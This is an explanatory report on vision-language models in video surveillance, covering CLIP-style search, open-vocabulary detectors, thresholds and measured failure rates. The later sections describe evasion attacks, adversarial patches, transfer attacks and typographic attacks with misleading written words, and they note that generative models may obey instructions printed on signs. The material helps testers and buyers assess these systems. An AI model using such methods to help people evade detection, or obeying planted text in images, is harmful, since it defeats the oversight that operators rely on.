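# Vulnerabilities of Open-Vocabulary and Vision-Language Models in Video Surveillance

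## How cameras are searched and described in words

Video surveillance systems increasingly use vision-language models, a general term for models that relate images to text. An investigator can type "person with a red backpack" and find matching moments in weeks of recordings. Security staff can ask for an alert whenever something blocks a fire exit, and a home camera can send its owner a sentence describing who came to the door instead of just a motion alert.

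These models overlook and confuse things even when nobody is trying to fool them. Text in view can bias an answer toward what the text says, and a model that writes descriptions may follow an instruction on a sign as if its operator had typed it. Researchers have also computed visible patterns, called adversarial patches, that can make a detector miss the person carrying one. Several vendors build on publicly released models, which has raised the concern that a single attack could work against many products. How justified that concern is depends a good deal on what happens to the footage between the camera and the operator's screen.

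### From a fixed list to free text

Older camera analytics look for objects and events on a predefined list. AxxonSoft's *Vision-Language Models (VLM) in Video Management Systems*, a software maker's account of its own field, describes the usual arrangement. A detector processes the frames of a camera stream and outputs structured data: an object class, coordinates, a confidence score, an event type and a time. A rule engine then checks the data against preconfigured conditions, such as a person crossing a line.

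The list of classes comes from training. COCO, a photo collection long used as a standard for training and testing detectors, has labelled boxes for 80 categories, as *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (2025) notes. Ladders are not among them. A detector trained only on COCO may detect the person on the ladder, but it has no output for "ladder", so users cannot set a rule for detecting one.

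Searches of recordings were also limited to predefined categories. The camera maker Axis let its customers filter by object type, vehicle type, colour and a few other descriptors. Axis' *Free-text search* (2026), a white paper on the feature now offered alongside those filters, describes the filters as highly precise but unable to find types of object that nobody defined beforehand. In May 2024, Verkada, which sells cloud-connected cameras, also moved from a fixed list of attributes for people and vehicles to a search box that accepts any phrase.

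An open-vocabulary system lets users decide after an event what to search for, without retraining the model, but it is harder to test. A buyer could measure an error rate for each class in an 80-class detector, but not for every English sentence that an open-vocabulary system accepts. A good result on "yellow pickup truck" is weak evidence that the system will also find a "person holding a ladder".

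### How an encoder matches an image with a sentence

Free-text search usually uses a CLIP-style encoder, which is a pair of networks. One network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that matching images and texts get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

The usual measure of "the same direction" is cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v, *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) writes it as the dot product of the two, divided by the product of their lengths:

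cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product multiplies the entries of the two embeddings pairwise and adds the results. The cosine runs from 1, for embeddings that point the same way, through 0 to −1, for embeddings that point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. If the text is (0.6, 0.8) and one image is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1, so the cosine is their dot product, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For a second image at (0.8, −0.6), the cosine is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1 in advance, so the dot product equals the cosine, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Comparison therefore takes very little computation, which is a large part of why the method suits archives.

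In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying texts. They first trained a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted the words without regard to their order learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard photo-classification test, three times faster. Training a network only to match captions with images, the contrastive method in CLIP's name, made learning another four times faster.

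The contrastive version works on batches. The two networks turn N images and their N texts into embeddings, and the training program compares every image with every text. N of those comparisons are true pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. The program then adjusts both networks so that the true pairs grow more similar and the mismatches less. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single step involved a little over a billion comparisons. For image i, the penalty that training tries to shrink is

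L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k)/τ) ]

where s(i,k) is the cosine between image i and text k. The temperature τ sets how sharply small differences count. A mirror-image penalty runs from each text to all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its own caption and 0.27 with the only other caption in the batch. The model learns τ during training, but Radford and colleagues capped the resulting multiplier at 100. At that cap the scores become 31 and 27, and the fraction inside the logarithm is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), so the correct caption gets a probability of about 0.98 even though the cosines differ by only 0.04. An operator can interpret a cosine only by comparing it with the scores of other candidates, because 0.31 does not mean a 31% chance of a match.

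Training also teaches the encoders only to distinguish an image's caption from the others in the batch. It therefore does little to preserve details in the embedding that seldom distinguish one caption from another, which is probably one reason these encoders count badly.

To classify an image with the trained pair, one writes each class name as a short text, embeds the texts, and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known conventional classifier, this way without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train ResNet-50. CLIP also gained some ability to read printed text, which vendors use in their products. Axis suggests "van with text Axis" as an example query.

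### Detectors that take a text and models that write one

An encoder gives one score for a whole image, while an open-vocabulary detector takes a text and returns boxes around whatever the text names, a task known as grounding. Early open-vocabulary detectors used CLIP directly. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* describes ViLD as the first to match CLIP's embeddings with regions of an image instead of the whole. RegionCLIP then trained on the regions themselves.

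The common design has two stages. First, a region proposal network marks regions that might contain an object of any class. Each region gets an embedding. In the design that *InterHier* (2026) describes, one part of the network then refines the edges of the box, while another compares the region's embedding with that of every class the user has named and assigns the class with the highest cosine similarity. The class names are usually inserted into a template. *Unveiling the Unknown* (2026) gives the example "A photo of a [CLS]", where [CLS] stands for the class name.

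A detector of this design can therefore fail at two stages. If the proposal stage marks no region around an object, there is nothing to compare with the text. If it does mark one, the match can still be wrong, and the detector picks the label with the highest cosine similarity even if none fits. If a user lists only "forklift" and "pallet jack", a floor-cleaning machine will get one of those two labels unless both scores fall below a set minimum.

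Some newer detectors link the stages. *OV-DEIM* (2026), a real-time detector, selects candidate regions by their similarity to the text, so the wording of a query affects both which regions the detector examines and how it labels them. *ObjEmbed* (2026) calculates its final score by multiplying the match with the text by a prediction of how well the box fits the object. In an invented example, a candidate with a text match of 0.8 and a predicted box fit of 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below one with a match of 0.6 and a fit of 0.9, which scores 0.54.

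Detectors also differ in when they combine text with the image, and this matters more for surveillance. Some mix the two in shared layers, and *ObjEmbed* notes that these detectors cannot produce embeddings independent of the query. To search last month's video, such a detector would have to process it again for every new query. In *WeDetect*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2025) process text and images separately. Their detector embeds each image region once and treats recognition as retrieval, which let them search stored data for objects.

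A generative vision-language model answers in sentences. An image encoder, often a CLIP-style one, turns the frame into a series of embeddings, roughly one for each small tile of the picture. A connecting layer converts these embeddings into the form the language model uses for words, and the system adds the operator's question to the same sequence. The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer ends. For video, the system does this with a selection of frames.

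A model that describes footage in sentences can answer questions that a single similarity score cannot, such as what somebody was carrying and whether they left it behind. But a fluent sentence does not show any uncertainty, whereas a reader can at least see when a cosine similarity is low.

The computation that vision-language models require limits where a system can use them. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Craw*, judged frame-by-frame processing with these models infeasible for large video collections. They had a reason to stress this because they were proposing a more efficient system, but commercial designs suggest the same. In the design that NVIDIA's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video* (2026) describes for developers, software first extracts key frames and events. A vision-language model then produces descriptions and embeddings of them, and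 later searches run over the stored embeddings. If a search relies on a description, any mistake in that description stays in the index until somebody reprocesses the footage.

### One person, from the yard to the results page

When a person with a red backpack walks past a camera connected to Axis's free-text search, the camera detects movement and tracks the moving object. It picks one cropped image from the whole track to represent the person. The server decodes the recorded video, cuts out that image and passes it to a foundation model, a large pretrained model that others can adapt. Axis uses an open-source model that it has tuned further on surveillance views. The model turns the crop into an embedding, which Axis calls a feature vector, and the server stores it with the time and position. If the customer has switched on background processing, all this happens before anyone searches;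 otherwise, the search has to wait for it.

The next morning, an investigator types "person with red backpack". A moderation module checks the phrase for offensive or prohibited wording, and the system logs it. The foundation model converts the phrase into a vector, and the server compares it with the stored vectors. The investigator then gets a list of thumbnails, starting with the best match, each with its camera, date and time.

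Each object has one vector, so a single crop represents the person's whole walk across the yard. If that crop shows them from the front, the backpack may be missing from the index, even if the camera filmed it clearly a second later. The first-stage detector matters even more because it decides which crops later models receive. Axis warns that searches for stationary objects will mostly fail because nothing triggers the process. If the detector does not register a person, they have no crop or vector, so no text query can find them.

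Verkada's system works in broadly the same way. Its cameras analyse people and vehicles at ten frames a second and link the detections into short tracks, according to a white paper by Verkada (2024). The system extracts the most informative crop from each track, for example one with high resolution and a visible face, and embeds it with an open-source version of CLIP.

Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search*, an engineering post from June 2025, reports more than 800 million embeddings a day from over a million devices, or somewhat under a thousand per device. A camera analysing ten frames a second covers 864,000 a day, so the encoder receives roughly one crop for every thousand frames the detector examines, and nearly all the filtering happens before the language-aware model runs.

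The system may change the user's query before searching. Verkada describes adding phrases such as "a photo of", because captions in the training data often contained them, and separating out any mention of a time or place. The search then loads only the stored files for the relevant period and narrows them by camera and object type. It computes the dot product of the query embedding with every remaining embedding and keeps the k highest-scoring results. This is exact k-nearest-neighbour search. Many databases use approximate versions that skip most comparisons and occasionally miss a close match. Verkada chose the exact method to avoid such misses, but an exact search will still rank a crop badly if the embedding represents it badly.

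The last step is to apply a score threshold. Verkada uses the distribution of scores for each query to set a range that counts as relevant, and shows only the results within it, so the cut-off varies from query to query. Axis's white paper describes a sorted list and mentions no cut-off.

Parts of the 2025 pipeline may well have changed since these accounts were written. Verkada (2026) announced a collaboration with NVIDIA on 1 July 2026, and Facilities Dive quotes Verkada as reporting a 68% improvement in its search's mean average precision (a summary score for ranked results) on "spatial-temporal understanding".

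Some systems embed whole frames instead of crops. Intel documents a video search tool for shops that cuts each camera's footage into short clips and embeds frames from them, so a person a detector missed still leaves some trace in the index. That trace may be weak, because each embedding also represents the shelves, the floor and everyone else in the frame.

### Four crops and a threshold

Suppose the query is "person with a red backpack" and the index holds four crops. All the numbers are invented.

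| Crop | What it shows | Similarity to the query | Correct match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person from behind, red backpack in full view | 0.31 | Yes |
| B | Person in a red jacket with a black shoulder bag | 0.27 | No |
| C | Person at dusk, red backpack half hidden | 0.24 | Yes |
| D | White van | 0.11 | No |

The ranking is A, B, C, D. Crop B ranks above C because it contains a lot of red and a bag, though not in the right combination.

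At a threshold of 0.29, the search returns only A. Precision, the share of returned results that are right, is 100%. Recall, the share of right answers that the search returned, is 50% because C is missing. Lowering the threshold to 0.26 adds B, which is wrong, so precision drops to 50% and recall stays at 50%. At 0.20 the search returns A, B and C, with precision of 67% and recall of 100%. Verkada says it prefers recall because an investigator can dismiss a wrong thumbnail but cannot judge one that never appears.

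The table also shows that a small drop in similarity can make a search miss someone. With the threshold at 0.20, crop C disappears from the results if its similarity falls by 0.05, even if it doesn't resemble a van or anything else in particular. Without a threshold, C would still rank third of four after the same fall. In an archive with a million crops, though, that fall could move it behind thousands of others, and few investigators scroll that far.

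A threshold that moves with the best score complicates this further. Suppose, in another invented example, that a system shows every crop scoring within 0.08 of the best. With A on top at 0.31, the cut-off is 0.23, and C is just included. If a fifth crop scores 0.36, the cut-off rises to 0.28 and C is excluded, although its own score hasn't changed. Anyone testing such a product should therefore use a full archive, because a handful of staged clips will give a different cut-off.

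### Alerts, archives and descriptions

Vendors use these models to raise live alerts, search recordings, and describe or triage events. The same error has different consequences in each use.

A live alert reports only the matches that score above a threshold, and nobody browses the near misses. Verkada's *Introducing AI-Powered Alerts* (2024) describes a feature that turns a search phrase into a standing alert, with a slider for sensitivity. For the query "person carrying crates and not wearing a safety vest", the company's own illustration estimates 3 alerts a day at one slider position and 271 at another. The illustration doesn't show how many of the 271 would be correct or how many real cases would be missed at the setting that gives 3.

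Alerts defined in words have spread quickly in 2026. Verkada (2026) added compound alerts, which fire only when several conditions are met at once. Motorola Solutions (2026) presented Avigilon Visual Alerts, which lets security staff define an alert in plain language, such as "blocked fire exit". It runs on the customer's premises without a cloud connection. Such alerts are closely related to search, and 3dEYE advertises that any search in its product can become a round-the-clock alert.

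Errors do less harm in searches of recordings than in live monitoring, because the investigator usually knows that something happened and can rephrase the query, or use the time of day to find the footage and watch it. Axis offers free-text search for recordings. AxxonSoft sells the two functions under separate names, Meta-Detector for live video and Meta-Search for the archive, and describes the first as attention and the second as reconstruction.

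In the third job, describing or triaging, operators rely on generated text to learn what the footage shows. Verkada now generates written summaries for the clips in an incident report. It also sells a deterrence feature that speaks to a loiterer through the site's equipment and can mention the person's clothing, so the person being described hears the model's output. Blink (2026), a maker of home cameras, compares generated video descriptions to decide whether several motion events belong to one activity and should share a notification. Two visitors who come to the door within minutes of each other and get similar descriptions could presumably be grouped into one notification.

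Triage often takes place inside an alert system. NVIDIA's *How Real-Time Video Alert Systems Detect and Notify Operators Across Camera Networks* (2026) describes a system in which object detection and vision-language models pick out events, and a verification step then filters out false positives. This filter helps operators who receive too many false alarms, but it is also another point at which a true alarm can be lost. A buyer should ask whether the system keeps rejected alerts and who reviews them.

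Product names are a poor guide to which kind of model a system uses. Intel's "VLM Recall Search" uses a CLIP-style encoder for matching by default, although many people now take "VLM" to mean a model that writes text. The difference matters when assessing attacks because generative models are built to follow instructions and encoders have no mechanism for doing so.

### The vocabulary of attacks

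*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term evasion for attacks that alter the input to a trained model without changing the model. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Nearly every attack that a person in front of a camera can carry out is a form of evasion.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, often spread over the whole image and too faint for a human to notice. To apply one, an attacker generally needs access to the image after the camera has captured it. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that works when it appears in the image. It can be an object in the scene, so the attacker needs no access to the video system. Attackers can also evade detection without any computation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial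 detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target, including its parameters, so the attacker can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. Vassilev and colleagues give testing against the worst case as the main reason to study such attacks, and a white-box result is best read as a measure of how harmful an attack could be. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals, but many published black-box attacks assume that the attacker can send the model inputs and see its answers, sometimes hundreds of times. A passer-by cannot see those answers, because the rankings and alerts go to the operator. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the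 attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

The remaining route is transfer, in which the attacker develops a white-box attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hopes that it also works on the target. A publicly released model is an obvious surrogate for any product built on it. Transfer is also why people fear that a single attack could work across vendors.

Researchers test attacks digitally, by editing image files, or physically, by placing a real object in front of a camera. A paper with "patch" in its title may describe only digital tests, because researchers can paste the pattern into stored images without printing it. A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the limits of the camera. A physical result is therefore stronger evidence than a digital one if the test conditions resemble those of an actual site. According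 to Vassilev and colleagues, detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attack must succeed in many overlapping boxes at different scales.

Papers mostly report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its goal, but they differ in which images they count. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 images right, and after the attack it gets 60 of those 80 wrong while the other 20 stay wrong. The success rate is 75% if the paper counts only the images the model originally got right, and 80% if it counts wrong answers over all 100 images. The 80% includes the 20 images that the model got wrong without any attack.

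The unit of measurement matters even more for video. A person who spends ten seconds in view of a detector running at ten frames a second appears in 100 frames. If an attack succeeds in 90% of them, the detector still finds the person in the other ten. If one detection is enough to start a track and store a crop, the person still ends up in the index.

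## What these systems miss without an attack

A miss takes a different form in each of the three jobs. In live monitoring, the system misses an event if it raises no alert. In a search of recordings, it misses a clip if the clip is absent from the results or ranks so low that the investigator never reaches it. When a generative model describes footage, it misses something relevant if the description leaves it out or gets it wrong, for example by saying "a man walks past a car" when the man broke the car's window.

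Darkness, distance, a bad crop or an awkward query can cause any of these errors without an attack. Evasion is a miss caused on purpose. An operator can't tell it from an ordinary miss, and a tester can do so only by filming the same scene with and without the attack. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people who carry a crafted pattern across a dim car park. If it also misses 35% of people who carry a blank sheet of the same size, the pattern accounts for 5 percentage points, but if it misses only 2% of them, the pattern accounts for 38. Readers can't tell which case applies if a paper reports only the 40%.

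A miss rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a system that raises an alert on every frame misses nothing. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used CLIP and three other ready-made encoders to score frames from four surveillance datasets by how far their embeddings lay from those of normal footage. At the setting that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, the median false-alarm rate was about 31,900 an hour. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that means flagging nearly nine normal frames in ten, which is hardly better than flagging at random. Most runs compared frames from one dataset with normal footage from another, but even within a single dataset the median was about 26,400 an hour. A real product should raise fewer false alarms, because it would merge neighbouring frames into one alarm and probably use a better scorer.

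### How losses multiply

A search can lose a person at several points between the camera and the results page. In this invented example, the first-stage detector registers 95% of the people who cross a yard. The system gets a usable crop of 90% of those, and a sensible query ranks 80% of the usable crops high enough for the investigator to see. The share of people who turn up is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

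Out of 100 people, the detector loses 5, poor cropping loses another 9.5 on average, and low ranking loses 17.1. The search therefore misses almost a third of them, although no stage loses more than a fifth of the people who reach it. A vendor who tests the encoder on clean crops would find that it ranks 80% of people high enough, but would miss the losses from detection and cropping.

Multiplying the three rates works only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. If the rates come from separate tests, their product may be too pessimistic on average, because the same hard cases tend to fail at every stage, and it will be much too optimistic for somebody in dark clothes at the far end of the yard. Adding cameras raises the same problem. Three cameras that each find 68% of people would together find 97% if their misses were independent, but they aren't, because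 a person in dark clothes wears the same clothes past all three.

An attacker needs to degrade only one stage. Halving the detector's rate halves the final result to 34%, however good the encoder is. The most informative test therefore covers the whole chain, by having people walk through the yard at known times and counting how many of them the search returns.

### One still crop per object

Axis indexes each tracked object by a single still crop. A better-timed crop can reveal a hidden backpack, but no single crop can show how an action unfolds. A crop of somebody halfway through a fall, for example, looks a lot like a crop of somebody tying a shoe. Axis tells customers to describe a situation as they would describe an image, and warns that searches for falling, running or stealing can be difficult.

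A single crop also can't show change. If a man arrives with a suitcase and leaves without it, a crop can show him with or without it, but not that he left it behind. Two people exchanging a bag will probably be cropped separately, and neither crop will show the exchange. Crops also leave out most of the background, so Axis advises against using words like "park" or "beach".

Search results also depend on the camera. According to Axis, older devices supply data based only on motion detection, while newer ones also classify objects. The same query may therefore work well on one camera and badly on another, so a test at the main entrance doesn't show how well the search will work at the back gate.

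### Events that fall between frames

If the software that selects frames for a generative model spreads N of them evenly over T seconds, they lie T/N seconds apart. An event that lasts d seconds, less than that gap, and starts at a random moment has this chance of including a sampled frame:

P = d / (T/N)

If a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are 37.5 seconds apart, so the chance that one captures a ten-second event is 10/37.5, or about 27%. Better image recognition can't help in the other 73% of cases because the model receives no frame of the event. With 16 frames spread over an hour, the chance drops to about 4%. Capturing at least one frame of any ten-second event in the ten-minute video would take 60 frames, and one frame of a scuffle may show only two people standing close together.

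Sixteen frames is a realistic sample size. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the sampling methods of 17 video models from 2024 and 2025. Many use a fixed number of frames, often 8, 16 or 32, while others take one or two frames a second.

Using more frames helps if the model performs poorly because it samples too few. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an open generative model, on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crimes, accidents and other incidents. The model's AUC, the chance that a random abnormal video gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, rose from 81.5% with 32 frames to 88.4% with 256. On another collection, UBnormal, it stayed near 59% regardless of the number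 of frames, so something other than missing frames must have been the problem there.

### Visible content that models fail to report

Cao and colleagues also measured how often video models overlook content that a human viewer would easily notice. They added clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos in three ways. The clip replaced four seconds of the video, played throughout in a small inset, or lay over the whole picture as a see-through layer. They then asked five open models directly whether the video contained the type of content they had added, and counted each "no" as an omission.

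| How the clip appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Small inset in every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| See-through layer over every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

These are average omission rates for the five models. Sparse sampling can explain only the top row, because the inset and the layer appeared in every frame the models received. Cao and colleagues propose two further causes. Many models save computation by merging the embeddings of neighbouring image tiles, for instance shrinking a 14 × 14 grid to 7 × 7, which blurs small details. The language model may also give too little weight to the image encoder's output. Their test of LLaVA-Video supports this second explanation. The model's encoder alone recognised the harmful videos much more often than the complete model did, while the two did about equally well on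 harmless ones.

The study leaves the ordinary miss rate unclear, though. ShareGPT4Video, one of the five models, answered "no" at least 90% of the time in every combination of clip and method. A model that answered "no" to every such question, regardless of the video, would get much the same result. Cao and colleagues tested only LLaVA-Video with progressively larger insets, up to the full frame. Its omission rate fell below 20% once the inset took up a large part of the picture, so the presentation clearly mattered for that model. For the other four, it is hard to tell how many of the omissions came from the way the clip appeared.

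Even when a model correctly answered "yes", it could get the details wrong. When Cao and colleagues asked for details, one answer placed an event at almost 103 minutes in a video that lasted 2 minutes and 39 seconds. Their method requires editing the video file, which a passer-by cannot do, but a real fight can also last only four seconds or take up a small corner of a wide view.

### The bias towards "normal"

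Generative models often raise few false alarms on surveillance footage but miss many events they should flag. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) calls this a normality bias and attributes it partly to training data, which contain many more everyday scenes than crimes.

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could spot anomalous behaviour in clips of one to three seconds from two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. With general instructions, the model usually missed more than 90% of the anomalous clips (recall below 10%), although its precision was mostly above 90%. Adding a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, raised the best recall on ShanghaiTech to 53%, with 81% precision, but recall on CHAD never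 passed 34%. Longer instructions didn't reliably help.

Some of these misses may reflect different definitions of an anomaly. Rashidi points out that the labels in ShanghaiTech and similar datasets mark what is statistically unusual, such as a bike on a walkway. A model told to look for "unsafe" or "unexpected" behaviour could reasonably not flag a cyclist. Either way, an alert for "people fighting" is likely to work better than one for "anything suspicious".

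The disagreement can't explain results on actual crimes. Kim and colleagues ran plain Qwen2.5-VL on 290 UCF-Crime videos, 140 of them abnormal. It raised no false alarms but caught only 51% of the abnormal videos. It recognised 89% of the arson videos and 80% of the vandalism, but only 23% of the burglaries and 19% of the shoplifting. With 140 videos spread over 13 categories, each percentage is based on few cases, but the order makes sense, since shoplifting looks much like ordinary shopping. Kim and colleagues then had separate parts of their system judge the setting, the objects and the sequence of events, and flagged a video if any part found it abnormal. Recall rose to 69% and precision fell to 93%, a trade-off many sites would accept.

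Poor picture quality probably worsens the models' bias towards normal interpretations. Domingos and colleagues found that one model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 40% on UCF-Crime and 79% on a collection of sharper videos, although the two collections contain partly different events. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning increases the bias, but their figures only partly support this. The four reasoning methods they compared scored between 42% and 52% at separating normal from abnormal videos, all above the plain model's 40%. The methods did worse than the plain model only at naming the type of crime.

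The bias also depends on the task. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on videos showing either a fight or normal activity. The models were right 82% to 86% of the time, but their false-positive rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%, so false alarms were a real problem too. Blurring faces for privacy lowered accuracy by another 2 to 5 points and raised false positives for all four models. Benschop and colleagues considered such models promising for simple tasks like this one, but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

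### Newer models and better crops

Some newer models do far better, though performance varies enormously. *Zoom In, Reason Out* (2026) compares models on 36 expressway recordings retrieved from incident reports. Each model received the video in eight-second windows and had to report an anomaly in the correct window.

| Model | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11% |
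| Qwen3.6-27B | 14% |
| GLM-4.6V | 19% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after motion analysis | 94% |

The last row shows the researchers' own system. It uses the same small model that scored 11% by itself, but conventional motion analysis first finds the vehicle that is moving oddly and crops close-up frames of it. The vehicles were small and far away, so the poor view had apparently limited the model more than any inability to recognise the event. For a buyer, the processing steps before the model can matter more than the choice of model.

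The comparison covers only windows that contained an incident, so it doesn't show how often each system would raise an alarm on normal traffic. A model that reported an anomaly in every window would have scored 100%. Kimi K2.6 also got the key details right in only 64% of the incidents. In about a fifth of all incidents, it raised the alarm but gave a wrong or incomplete account.

Triage systems can be useful despite such misses. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about one frame per second of video. The most reliable model flagged something in over 66% of the videos and cut review time by more than 85%. All 950 videos came from UCF-Crime categories of crime, accident or similar incidents, so up to a third may have passed without any flag, and a flag counted even if it fell on the wrong moment. The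 system also treats an "uncertain" answer as no alert. This reduces the number of alarms but can leave incidents unflagged, so buyers should ask how a product handles uncertain answers.

### Queries with "not", numbers and actions

A search can also fail because of how the encoder handles the query, most clearly when the query contains a negation. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for a photograph from four options. CLIP was right 69.1% of the time when the correct caption stated what was there, but only 6.8% of the time when it stated only what was absent. Guessing would give 25%. CLIP scored lower because it favors captions that name a visible object, even after a "no". In one example, it chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over a caption that correctly ruled out a car.

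Negation harms searches less, because the rest of the query still helps. In the same study, the right image came first for 30.4% of ordinary captions and 25.0% of versions with a negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports similar drops of about 7 to 8 percentage points in how often the right image appeared among the first five.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trace the problem with negation to training. CLIP's output depends mainly on which words occur and much less on how they relate. People rarely write captions about what a picture lacks, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) puts the share at no more than 0.7% of training captions. A training batch will hardly ever contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so training barely penalizes an encoder that ignores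 the "not".

The text encoder does register negation internally. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its middle layers that distinguished negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy. By shifting the encoder's internal values in the direction the classifier had found, they raised the share of correct first results from about 45% to 54%, as judged by a generative model. Pokhrel and colleagues instead split the query into what should and shouldn't appear in the image and scored the parts separately, which raised a later CLIP model's score on the caption test from 24.8% to 82.4%. That result relies on comparing the four captions with one another, which a search box can't do, but their method also gave smaller gains in ordinary retrieval.

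*What "Not" to Detect* (2025) describes a related weakness in open-vocabulary detectors, which tend to treat a described object as present and so are bad at rejecting descriptions that fit nothing in the picture. These weaknesses matter for safety alerts like Verkada's example of a person "not wearing a safety vest", because a plain CLIP-style encoder might well favour people who are wearing one. A vendor may handle "not" separately, which a buyer can check by running the query with and without the word. If the results barely change, the product is ignoring it.

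Counting is another weakness, though generative models can help. In *SOVABench*, Rabasseda, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on two sets of counting questions. It got 29% and 34% right, where guessing would give 10%. They then had MiniCPM-V 4.5, a generative model, describe each image with attention to numbers, and matched the descriptions with the possible answers. This raised the scores to 76% and 55%. Axis advises customers against queries such as "three persons". With one crop per object, there may be no crop that shows all three people.

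Actions remain hard even for generative models. Rabasseda and colleagues, some of whom work for the video software maker Milestone Systems, collected surveillance clips of actions around vehicles and used each clip to search for others showing the same action. On a scale where random ordering scores 3.4 and a perfect ranking scores 100, CLIP reached 29.1 and the best system 38.3. They also tested how well the systems distinguished opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door or entering and leaving a car. The best system on this test, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.9, compared with 50.3 for random ordering.

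The researchers had made the task easier by trimming every clip to a single action and cropping it to the people and vehicles involved. Sampling up to seven frames a second instead of one made almost no difference, so sparse sampling did not cause the errors. The generated descriptions included objects that weren't there, left out the movement or reversed its direction. An investigator who needs to know whether someone was loading or unloading a van will have to watch the clip.

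## Typographic attacks with misleading words in view

Visible text can also cause errors, and people can exploit this. In a typographic attack, someone places readable words in view so that a model reports what is written instead of what is there. For example, a handwritten note reading "taxi" next to a clock can make a model classify the clock as a taxi. The attacker needs no software and no access to the model.

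*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) traces the attack to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Gabriel Goh and colleagues. Goh's team found individual units in CLIP that responded to the same thing whether it was photographed, drawn or written as a word. A written label can therefore activate the same unit as the object it names, even when that object is absent. When the team stuck handwritten labels on objects, CLIP classified the objects by their labels.

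Words that a generative model obeys as a command are a different attack.

### Why an encoder learns to read

CLIP-style encoders learn to read without being explicitly taught, because their training rewards it. Many images on the web, such as those of book covers, shop fronts, packaging and posters, have captions that repeat the printed words. Suppose a training batch contains forty photographs of white mugs, and only one mug has "Lisbon" printed on it. If that photograph's caption mentions Lisbon, the encoder can use the printed word to match them, but not the mug's shape or colour. Training therefore strengthens the features that detect the word. The training loss is the same whether the encoder finds the right caption by reading or by recognising the object.

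*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes both abilities to this training objective and describes them as entangled. The object and the lettering both contribute to the same embedding, so a high cosine similarity to "taxi" could come from a car or from a note with the word on it.

### The attention heads that carry the words

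Most recent work on this weakness concerns vision transformers, the usual design for these encoders. A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and gives each tile an embedding. It adds another embedding, the class token, which collects information from the tiles and comes to represent the whole image. In each layer, several attention heads move information between these embeddings. Each head assigns attention weights to the embeddings and passes on a weighted mix of their contents.

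In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested where in the network written words reach the class token. They overlaid wrong class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. After every layer, they trained one simple classifier to recover the object from the class token and another to recover the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while the word was hard to recover in the early layers. Accuracy for the word then rose steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer in every encoder they tested.

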